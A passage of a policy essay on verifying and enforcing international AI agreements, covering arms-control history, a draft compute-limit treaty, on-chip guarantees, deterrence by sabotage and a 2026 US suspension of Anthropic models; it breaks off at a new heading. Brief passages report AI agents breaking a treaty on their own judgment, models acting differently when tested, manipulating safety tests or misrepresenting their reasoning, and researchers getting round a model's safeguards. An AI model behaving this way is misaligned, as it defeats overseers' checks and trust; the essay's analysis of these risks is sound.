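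The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for civilian work, because inspectors have to look in more places. It is also worse when the activity takes place near other secrets. For example, checking a ban on producing nuclear material for bombs requires visits to a few large plants, while checking a ban on turning that material into bombs could require searches of many military bases.

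### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Spying couldn't settle the matter. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, and the truth came out only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

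To be convincing, inspections would have had to cover the palaces where Saddam lived and the security office that protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. They obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites, and Washington took this as a sign of hidden weapons.

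The Iraqi case supports the claim that a government may refuse inspections even when it has no forbidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. That is harder to establish, because it assumes Washington would have left Saddam in power once it felt sure he had no forbidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships through the Washington and London naval treaties, without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Aircraft and armies were much harder to count, since a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers. Allied supervision of Germany had shown that inspectors could count them, and France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement.

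Britain refused because its stocks of war material were so low that it relied on other countries not knowing. If France saw what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend France. This case helps explain which weapons governments limit. The naval treaties restrained the building of large warships for over a decade, while competition in aircraft and land forces continued.

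Cold War talks on freezing strategic weapons failed in 1964, but similar talks produced SALT I, the first strategic arms limitation agreement, after satellites had made missile silos easy to watch. Intermediate-range missiles moved on trucks and could escape satellites, so an agreement on them needed inspectors. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets.

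From 1986 the Americans worked on a narrower plan that would give inspectors access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. This is the most encouraging case for AI, because a better inspection method helped rescue a negotiation that had failed.

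According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore mattered in some very large arms races, but three chosen settings can't show how often it prevents agreements in general.

### When domestic politics opens the way

Domestic politics, as well as inspection methods, changed before the INF Treaty. In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, makes arms control more likely because it makes rivals less sure of each other. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

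How much states already trust each other affects the monitoring they choose. Two states that trust each other may restrain themselves without a formal agreement. If a change of government makes one of them less predictable, they may hedge by signing an agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that expect each other to cheat normally sign nothing. If politics on one side becomes unsettled, the other may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring.

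Suppose Washington is 90% sure that Beijing would break an AI agreement, and a change of leaders in Beijing lowers its estimate to 60%. Washington still expects cheating, but the chance that Beijing would comply has risen from 10% to 40%, which could make an agreement worth trying if inspections are strict enough.

The INF negotiations fit this account. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. These doubts and the better inspection plan came in the same few years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

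Vaynman's theory gives some hope for an agreement between the United States and China, since neither side has to become friendly first. But two governments that expect cheating would need intensive monitoring, which makes the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets most dangerous. Even if a change of leaders made them willing to negotiate, they might still lack a safe way to inspect each other.

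### What outsiders can see of AI

Like battleships, large data centres take a long time to build, and satellites can photograph them and measure the heat they give off. They also use a great deal of electricity. Governments can also try to track their chips from the factory.

It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and a satellite image doesn't show which. A better training algorithm may exist only as a few pages of code. Governments could also hide chips at undeclared sites, and accounting for every chip gets harder as the world's supply grows.

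To learn more, inspectors would have to go inside, where they might come across several kinds of secret:

- a model's weights
- the algorithms and data that give a developer its lead
- customers' private information
- military or intelligence work on the same machines
- weaknesses in the building's physical and computer security, which would help someone planning sabotage.

Suppose inspectors from Birch's government read Alder's training records to check that Alder has kept to a compute limit. If they take Alder's best algorithm home, Alder can lose its lead while both countries obey the treaty. Even a count of chips can be sensitive. A complete inventory of China's advanced chips would show Washington how well its export controls were working and where smugglers had got around them.

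The two governments don't yet have much of this information about their own companies. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian article on the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026, points out that no American federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share that power and some lack technical expertise.

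Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind services for the public. But the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during training. No American rule does either, although Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators voluntarily. Without seeing inside its own laboratories, a government can't honestly vouch for them to another government.

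### A treaty based on counting chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that relies heavily on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with as many other countries as possible joining. These two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which would act only by consensus. Each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections.

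The draft allows people to keep using existing models but restricts the training of new ones. Nobody outside a monitored facility could have a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table adds an estimate of how long a cluster of that size, running at half its maximum speed, would take to reach each limit.

| Total training operations | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time for 16 H100s |
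|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 | Developers need approval, inspectors monitor the run, and only approved methods are allowed | About two weeks |
| Above 10^23 | Ban on further training of a model that has already had its main training | About five months |
| Above 10^24 | Ban on all training runs | About four years |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit for new models. Scher and colleagues expect the limit on unmonitored clusters to make illegally large runs too slow to be practical. That seems right for training a new model from scratch, which would take four years, but less convincing for further training of an existing model, because someone could break the limit in about five months without owning enough chips to be inspected.

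To find existing chips, governments would combine company reports, sales records, electricity data, spying, whistleblower tips and inspections of suspicious sites. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. Devices on the chips might later take over some of this work.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would gradually undermine the compute limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone.

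They believe at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them. The Iraqi case suggests a problem with this, since a foreign official who interviews a leading researcher could also try to recruit the researcher as a spy. The restrictions would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but somebody would have to decide which self-driving methods could also improve a general model.

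Countries outside the coalition would have no access to AI chips or chipmaking equipment that could help them develop superintelligence without supervision. The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions and could then disrupt a dangerous project. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest one similar to its agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which it already accepts nuclear inspections.

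The countries would begin with measures to share information and build confidence, then add restrictions as political support grew. This order is sensible because the early steps would show whether the two governments could handle small disclosures before they had to accept foreign inspectors in their data centres.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their agreement. The political will for it doesn't exist, and their numbers are guesses that need more study. The United States would give up its technological lead, everyone would lose some benefits of better AI, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and computers. Inspections might leak sensitive information. Because the chips would still exist, a country that openly abandoned the agreement might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. A new kind of AI that needed few chips could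 also defeat the monitoring system.

The draft would require a lot of openness. A long halt might make some secrets less valuable, because a rival that stole a new training method couldn't legally use it in a large run. But the method would still be extremely valuable to a country that planned to break the agreement. The halt would therefore protect Alder's secrets only as long as everyone expected it to last.

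### Proof from inside the chip

A device like the INF sensor could reduce how much inspectors need to see. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed version for AI chips. A small security processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing and certify facts about the chip's use. For example, it might confirm, without revealing the model or the data, that a training run had stayed below 10^24 operations.

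Each side would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could design it together or each supply a processor, and the chip would shut down if the processors gave different results. Testers would also sample devices at random from the factory. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That would help against large-scale cheating, but a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a model.

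Aarne and Petrie compare two ways to use such chips. In a verification-based agreement, the chips would report what they had done, and governments would respond if a report showed a violation or failed to arrive. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would block forbidden computations, and no country could change the rules without the consent of all or most of the others.

Their model of stability has two equal powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The agreement holds as long as

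value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × first defector's chance of winning < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement holds unless the first defector has more than about a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to about 56%, so even a small head start could make cheating attractive.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably give the first defector the smallest gain in its chance of winning. A country that detected cheating could immediately use its own chips without restriction. Under a ruleset, the cheat might have found a way around the rules while its rival's chips were still restricted by them. If the first defector's chance of winning were 60% under the verification-based agreement and 80% under the ruleset, then on the same assumptions cheating would be worth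 0.81 under the former and 1.08 under the latter. A country would therefore be tempted to cheat only under the ruleset.

A ruleset would work better than verification if a few hours of unrestricted computing were enough for a decisive advantage, because nobody could respond to a report in time. Aarne and Petrie didn't find that scenario plausible in 2025. But they warn that a verification-based agreement could suddenly collapse into a very dangerous race, since every country would already have the chips to start one.

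The model treats defeat by a rival as just as bad as a catastrophe, which may make cheating look less attractive than it is. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit of 74% would fall to about 68%. The model also assumes that the powers start level, and it leaves out the possibility that verification itself reveals secrets. It doesn't cover unclear evidence either. For example, a government might claim that a shipment of chips had sunk at sea, and its rival would have to decide whether to believe it.

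When Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025, there was no flexHEG design that rival states trusted, and no international body to oversee production or keep a register of chips. They thought existing commercial security devices would probably be too weak for this, especially against physical tampering. It may not be possible to write rules that let a chip recognise every dangerous computation, because the danger often depends on what people do with the result. A working device would also do nothing about the powerful chips already in use without one.

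### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI agents can carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. A government's agent might also break a treaty without being told to, because it judged that this would help the government. Other countries couldn't easily tell whether officials had ordered the violation. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use agents that generally follow instructions but refuse to do anything that would violate a particular treaty.

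Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and an official tells an agent to split a larger run into two runs of 6 × 10^23. Before acting, the agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply and work out whether the two runs counted as one. If the text was unclear, the agent could consult other legal sources or the rulings of a tribunal the treaty set up. It would then estimate the risk of a violation and refuse if that risk exceeded the level the treaty allowed.

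Other governments might then need to inspect less of what the agents did. They would still need to know that the agents were treaty-following and that nobody had replaced them with obedient copies after the inspectors left. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges this problem. FlexHEGs might one day confirm which agent was running on a chip, but that would make the proposal depend on a second technology that isn't ready. Officials could also do the forbidden work themselves or give it to an ordinary program.

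No agents can yet do this reliably. Language models have become better at legal reasoning, and AI-written arguments received average to superior scores in a major international law competition for students in 2025. But the judges found the legal analysis in those arguments weak. Models still invent sources, and some have behaved differently when they recognised they were being tested.

An agent's written reasoning may also misrepresent how it reached its decision. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how to identify a rule of customary international law without using that method. An inspector who read such an agent's explanation for obeying a treaty would learn little about what the agent would do next time.

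### Whether a pact can work without trust

Some people hope that better verification could make trust between the United States and China unnecessary. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that perfect verification is impossible but argues that a pact could still work if detection were likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that both sides preferred to comply. She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as AI systems doing much more AI research by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or a sudden rise in chip use.

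Coe and Vaynman's model supports part of this. If inspections are good enough, Washington doesn't have to believe that Beijing is honest. But Beijing has to believe that Washington won't use what the inspectors learn to attack or overtake it, as Saddam feared it would, so Beijing still needs some protection if it lets inspectors in.

Wagman's warning signs make this harder. A satellite might pick up a new data centre, but only someone with access to a laboratory could measure how much of its research was done by AI or tell whether a model was manipulating tests. Her pact could therefore need more intrusive checks than a limit on chips would, even though it would restrict development less.

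The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that, rather than negotiate a package deal, the two governments should take the smaller step of showing each other what they fear and what they are doing about it, and should keep this separate from their economic rivalry. That separation will be difficult, as a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has already warned that safety talks could become another way to hold back Chinese technology. Voluntary reporting is also limited, with only five of ten leading Chinese developers reporting safety test results with any of their releases over the past year.

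In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that the two countries first build trust through regular exchanges between experts on testing and reducing risks, without binding commitments. These exchanges would reveal few secrets and could begin soon, but the experts could agree on an excellent test for dangerous biology skills and still not know whether a secret laboratory was using it.

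The claim that a pact can work without trust is most convincing for a narrow agreement about what each side can check from outside. The United States and China could, for example, declare their largest data centres and check each other's declarations with satellites and electricity data, much as the interwar powers watched each other's shipyards. This would do little to reveal small hidden sites or better algorithms. A limit on what happens inside the data centres would need either inspectors both sides could tolerate or devices neither side could secretly alter, and the two governments have agreed on neither.

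## Enforcement and protection by a dominant power

Inspections deter cheating only if somebody acts on what the inspectors find. Many proposals give that job to a dominant power, a state with enough of a lead to shape, enforce or ignore the rules that others follow. A dominant power can punish countries that break the rules. When a country gives up a capability, the dominant power can also protect it from neighbours that keep theirs, and can share with it some of the benefits it would otherwise have gained.

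Protection and access to AI models address different reasons for breaking a limit. Suppose Larch, an invented country with no frontier developer, thinks its own AI programme would be worth 10 to it, with 6 from security against a hostile neighbour and 4 from economic growth. Sanctions that did 12 worth of harm to Larch would stop the programme, but Larch would start it once that harm fell below 10. If the dominant power reliably protected Larch and sold it good models cheaply, Larch would have no reason to build its own. If the power sold it models but did not protect it, Larch would still gain 6 in security from building its own.

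### Why one country might pay for everyone

The economist Charles Kindleberger made the classic argument for a dominant power in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought the slump of the 1930s became so deep and long because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Steadying it required a country to keep buying other countries' goods when prices collapsed, keep lending abroad and supply cash to banks in a panic. Political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international order needs a single state with the power and the will to maintain it.

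Suppose enforcing AI safety rules worldwide would cost 40 a year and prevent harm worth 100 a year, spread in proportion to the size of each economy. A country with half the world's economy avoids harm worth 50, so it will pay the whole cost even if nobody else contributes. If its share of the world economy falls to 30%, it loses 10 by paying alone, and the theory predicts that enforcement will decay.

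Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can outlast the power that built them, because they are easier to maintain than to create. They give members regular information about who is complying, make the next negotiation easier and give each member a reputation to protect. If four countries each have a quarter of the world's economy, none will pay 40 alone to gain 25. But each will pay 10 if it expects the other three to do the same, and a treaty body that publishes the accounts makes it easier to believe that they will. A country that stopped paying would save 10 this year but risk losing 25 in every later year.

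Keohane's main evidence came from trade, money and oil, where rich market economies had many interests in common. Military rivals have fewer, and each may refuse a deal that benefits both if the other would gain more. His reply also helps less with AI because there is no inspectorate with decades of experience to inherit. Someone still has to build one, which is harder than maintaining one.

### How the superpowers limited the spread of the bomb

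The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those members could have civil nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. More than 30 countries have explored building a bomb, but only nine have one today.

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union gave up secrecy and shared nuclear technology with allies such as France and China, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). They began cooperating soon afterwards, when they created the International Atomic Energy Agency to place safeguards on this assistance.

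In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to events within the two superpowers' alliances. France tested a nuclear bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China broke with Moscow and, in 1964, tested its own bomb. Both superpowers learned that an ally with nuclear weapons is much harder to lead, so they colluded to stop others from acquiring them.

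Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have limited the spread of nuclear weapons as effectively alone. Suppose a bomb is worth 6 units to a country, and American sanctions would do it 10 units of harm. If the Soviet Union offsets 7 of that, the net harm is 3, less than the bomb is worth, so the country builds it. The country would not build it if the Soviet Union joined the sanctions, because the harm would then exceed the bomb's value.

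Even two superpowers can't coerce every state, so Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty must also offer most states a good enough bargain that they comply willingly. If 30 countries could build a bomb and the superpowers can put serious pressure on only three at a time, the bargain has to satisfy the other 27. If it satisfies only 20, at least seven countries can build one, and their neighbours may then reconsider complying. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, similarly describes a mix of threats and bribes that the superpowers could adjust for different countries.

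Commercial rivalry can undermine this arrangement. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe describes a free market in nuclear technology from the 1950s, in which suppliers competed so hard for customers that by the 1970s the market looked like a dangerous route to nuclear weapons. It had played a key role in India's nuclear programme.

Coe and Vaynman support their account with records of the treaty negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. However, the superpowers may have cooperated for other reasons. Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb, and once the two arsenals were roughly equal, both sides had more to lose from new nuclear states. If these reasons mattered most, difficult allies alone might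 not be enough to make two rivals cooperate.

The treaty also partly supports Keohane. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, four years after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the United States was then stronger than ever, so the extension did not test how the treaty would fare without a dominant power. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026) warns that competition between the great powers is now eroding the system and that a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia could bring unchecked proliferation.

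### What protection did for allies and for Ukraine

The United States has also promised to defend dozens of allies, many of which could have built nuclear weapons. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, 2014) compared countries with and without such guarantees over several decades and found that those with guarantees were significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The result is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure precisely because so few countries have ever built a bomb. Guarantees also usually come with pressure, so threats may account for some of the apparent effect of protection.

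South Korea shows how protection and enforcement can work together. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from the country, and the South Korean government, worried about being abandoned, started a secret nuclear weapons programme. When the United States found out, it threatened to withdraw the rest of its protection. Rather than lose that protection, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could extract plutonium, and American troops stayed.

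Ukraine received much less protection. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia, and in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its independence and borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

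Ukraine received the benefits promised in a related deal, including fuel for its nuclear power stations, but the protection failed. The memorandum offered "assurances", and no signatory had promised to fight for Ukraine. Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. The United States and Britain later sent Ukraine large amounts of military aid, but the memorandum didn't oblige them to.

It is less clear that Ukraine made a mistake by signing the Budapest Memorandum. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to turn the warheads into a working deterrent, while facing pressure from Russia and the West. So the case is better evidence about weak promises than about what would have happened if Ukraine had kept the weapons.

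Several features separate Ukraine from South Korea:

- The United States had a treaty commitment to help defend South Korea against an armed attack. In Ukraine's case, it mainly promised to consult and to leave Ukraine alone.
- American troops in South Korea would have been caught up in any invasion, which made it hard for Washington to stay out. Ukraine had no American or British garrison.
- South Korea's main enemy was outside the alliance, whereas Ukraine's attacker was one of the countries that had signed the promise.
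- Washington could reward South Korea's restraint year after year. Once the warheads had left Ukraine, the other signatories had already received what they wanted most.

A country that gives up frontier AI should ask what its protector has to do in a crisis and what the protector would lose by doing nothing.

### Would the same bargain work for AI?

For this bargain to apply to AI, a state without frontier developers would have to accept limits in return for protection and access. The dominant power would have to be able to keep supplying both.

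Many countries would give up little at first by accepting the limits. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, believes that the French developer Mistral has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks the large data centres and power stations needed to catch up. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe should secure access to American models through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by threats over trade. But Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop its own models because the United States can shut off access at any time. A promise of access would be much more likely to satisfy Röttger than Rieck.

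The less a country can fall back on after a cut-off, the more reliable the promise of access has to be. Suppose uninterrupted access to American models would be worth 10 to Larch, while its own weaker models would be worth 4. If Larch would have nothing after a cut-off, it should accept the limits only if it thinks its chance of keeping access is above 40%. If it could keep running older models on its own computers, and these were worth 2, the chance would only need to be above 25%. A treaty that guaranteed countries a copy of older models could therefore make the bargain easier to accept, although it would also create more copies that could be stolen.

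The value of protection is harder to estimate. Some of it is technical, because a country with access to the best models can find and repair weaknesses in its banks and power stations before an attacker exploits them. Military protection matters more to some countries than others. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most valuable tasks as well as people, would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. If he is right, France needs an American promise of military protection less than Larch does, because Larch has no nuclear weapons.

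The chip supply chain gives the United States and its partners unusual power to impose penalties. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI points out in an essay for Persuasion that Taiwan's factories depend on machines from a single Dutch company, and that an American company, Nvidia, designs most of the advanced chips they make. Like Scher and colleagues, he proposes that a coalition use export controls and sanctions against outsiders.

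The United States holds this power only as part of a coalition, because Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cooperate. Miotti also expects it to fade as algorithms improve and chips get smaller. A dominant power might then lose its main way of punishing violators, even if it were still willing to protect others.

China can already offset some of what Washington withholds, much as Moscow could offset American sanctions. If Larch loses access to American models worth 10 but can switch to Chinese ones worth 7, it loses only 3. This alternative weakens American punishment, but it also makes it less risky for Larch to accept a deal that relies on American promises, because a cut-off would do less damage.

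### Eighteen days in June

Continued access is the hardest part of the bargain for Washington to promise. In June 2026 foreign users found out how quickly it could stop. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected organisations to find weaknesses in their own software. Before June, Anthropic had given organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos for this purpose, including operators of health, power and water systems, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

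On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, wherever they lived. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no exemption for allies. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

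The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to Tech Policy Press, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small because weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But if its tests were right, the order took a useful defence away from hospitals and power companies, while attackers could still use other models to find those flaws.

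G7 leaders met in France three days later. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reports. Canada's leader saw the order as a sign of the risk of relying on a few powerful American companies, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. The French president argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could stop at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, access despite the restrictions.

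The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, which stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and more information about misuse. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Users around the world regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

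Washington had never guaranteed its allies access, so the June suspension broke no promise to them and can't show whether the United States would honour a treaty. Without one, it acted within days, gave Anthropic no detailed reasons and settled the matter with the company, while foreign governments had no formal say. The quick restoration is some evidence that American commercial interests protect foreign users too, since Anthropic wanted its customers back and Macron's warning about sales applied to every American developer.

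Governments are most likely to restrict powerful models during a crisis, when other countries may need them most. If Larch lost access for 18 days of the year at random, it would lose only about 5% of the value of access. But if half the yearly value of a cyberdefence model came from a two-week crisis, Larch would lose half of what it was relying on by losing access for those two weeks.

The episode also didn't settle when Washington could do this again. Tech Policy Press notes that Lutnick's letter easing the rules on Mythos did little to answer deeper questions about using export controls this way. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that in the same month OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners approved by the administration, at the government's request. A serious guarantee would need to specify which dangers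 justify a suspension, give partners notice where possible and let them keep a fallback. Whether the United States could be held to such terms is a separate problem, as is the risk that it would abuse its own lead.

### When two powers are nearly equal

If neither the United States nor China is strong enough to lead alone, they could police other countries together. Neither would then offset the other's sanctions. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues relies on this cooperation, since the draft gives the United States and China each a veto.

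The two governments have some reason to cooperate. Fearon expects the main danger of AGI to be that it could help small groups build biological, chemical or radiological weapons and turn societies against themselves. Those groups could threaten both governments, just as new nuclear states threatened both superpowers. But each government may also want foreign customers to depend on its own technology. The superpowers shared nuclear technology widely before they learned to limit that sharing, and models are much easier to copy than reactors.

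Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI, because military and civilian systems are often identical. The cartel would require military systems to look different from civilian ones, for example by using separate hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts, avoid losing lucrative markets or get state help with the costs of complying.

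Separating military and civilian AI systems could reduce misunderstandings between armies, but it wouldn't necessarily make the civilian systems safe. A developer could keep the two completely separate and still lose control of a civilian system.

Joint policing also does not constrain the countries with the most dangerous projects. The superpowers accepted the NPT partly because it let them keep their own nuclear weapons, and some of the countries without them still resent this. The most capable AI systems are in the United States and China, which could agree completely on stopping Larch and still race each other.

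### Deterrence by sabotage

Alternatively, the two might deter each other from racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back because it would expect its rivals to sabotage any AI project that came close to letting it dominate them. The rivals might start with spying and secret tampering, go on to cyberattacks against the power supply or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

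Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the major powers are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They want governments to make it safer by making clear how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and letting others see more of what happens inside.

The threat of sabotage works only if the project's owner would rather give up than risk it, and the rival would rather attack than let the project continue. Suppose a project costs 20 and would bring its owner 100 if it succeeded. The owner gives up only if it thinks sabotage has more than an 80% chance of stopping the project. Suppose also that the rival would lose 100 if the project succeeded, and that sabotage carries a 25% risk of a war in which the rival would lose 80. The rival's expected loss from attacking is then 20, so it should attack once it thinks the project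 has more than a 20% chance of success, assuming the sabotage would work.

Each of these numbers could easily be wrong. A developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places, so destroying one data centre might only delay the project. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, describes how states can protect AI projects by hiding them, strengthening buildings and preparing to recover from attacks. If the United States used these measures to cut the chance of successful sabotage to 50%, going ahead would be worth 30 on average and the threat would no longer deter it. China would then have a reason to attack before the defences were finished.

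The rival also needs to know when to act, and satellite images of a data centre won't show whether its owner is close to success. China may act too late if it waits for proof, but if it acts on suspicion, it may attack an ordinary commercial project and start the war it was trying to avoid. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, as long as some of its missiles survive, whereas sabotage has to come before the targeted project succeeds.

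Leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can do. Fearon argues that AGI won't defeat nuclear deterrence, which should make sabotage less tempting because China could still retaliate after an American breakthrough. But Mueller and Miles Brundage warn that a government might strike first if it merely feared losing its deterrent. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about each side's capabilities, and that a faster but more open race might be more stable. Brundage disagrees, because speed pushes developers to cut corners on safety.

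Secrecy also causes problems after an attack. Mueller notes that the victim of a cyberattack, assassination or sabotage may not know who was responsible, so the threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent. Washington might blame Beijing for an accident or for someone else's attack. The victim of hidden sabotage also learns little about which projects its rival won't tolerate.

Mueller also suggests making attacks less attractive by offering rivals transparency or shared technology. China would have less reason to risk a war over an American project if it could see that the project was not close to a decisive advantage and would get some of the benefits. In the calculation above, inspections that lowered China's estimate of the project's chance of success from 30% to 10% would change its best choice from attacking to waiting. The threat of sabotage might therefore push both sides towards an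 agreement on inspections.

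## Whether a dominant power can bind itself

China would have less reason to attack an American AI project if it believed the United States would never use the resulting AI against it. The United States could promise this, and both sides would prefer a believable promise to a war. But the promise would matter most once the United States was so far ahead that nobody could punish it for breaking its word.

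### Why a rising state's promise is hard to believe

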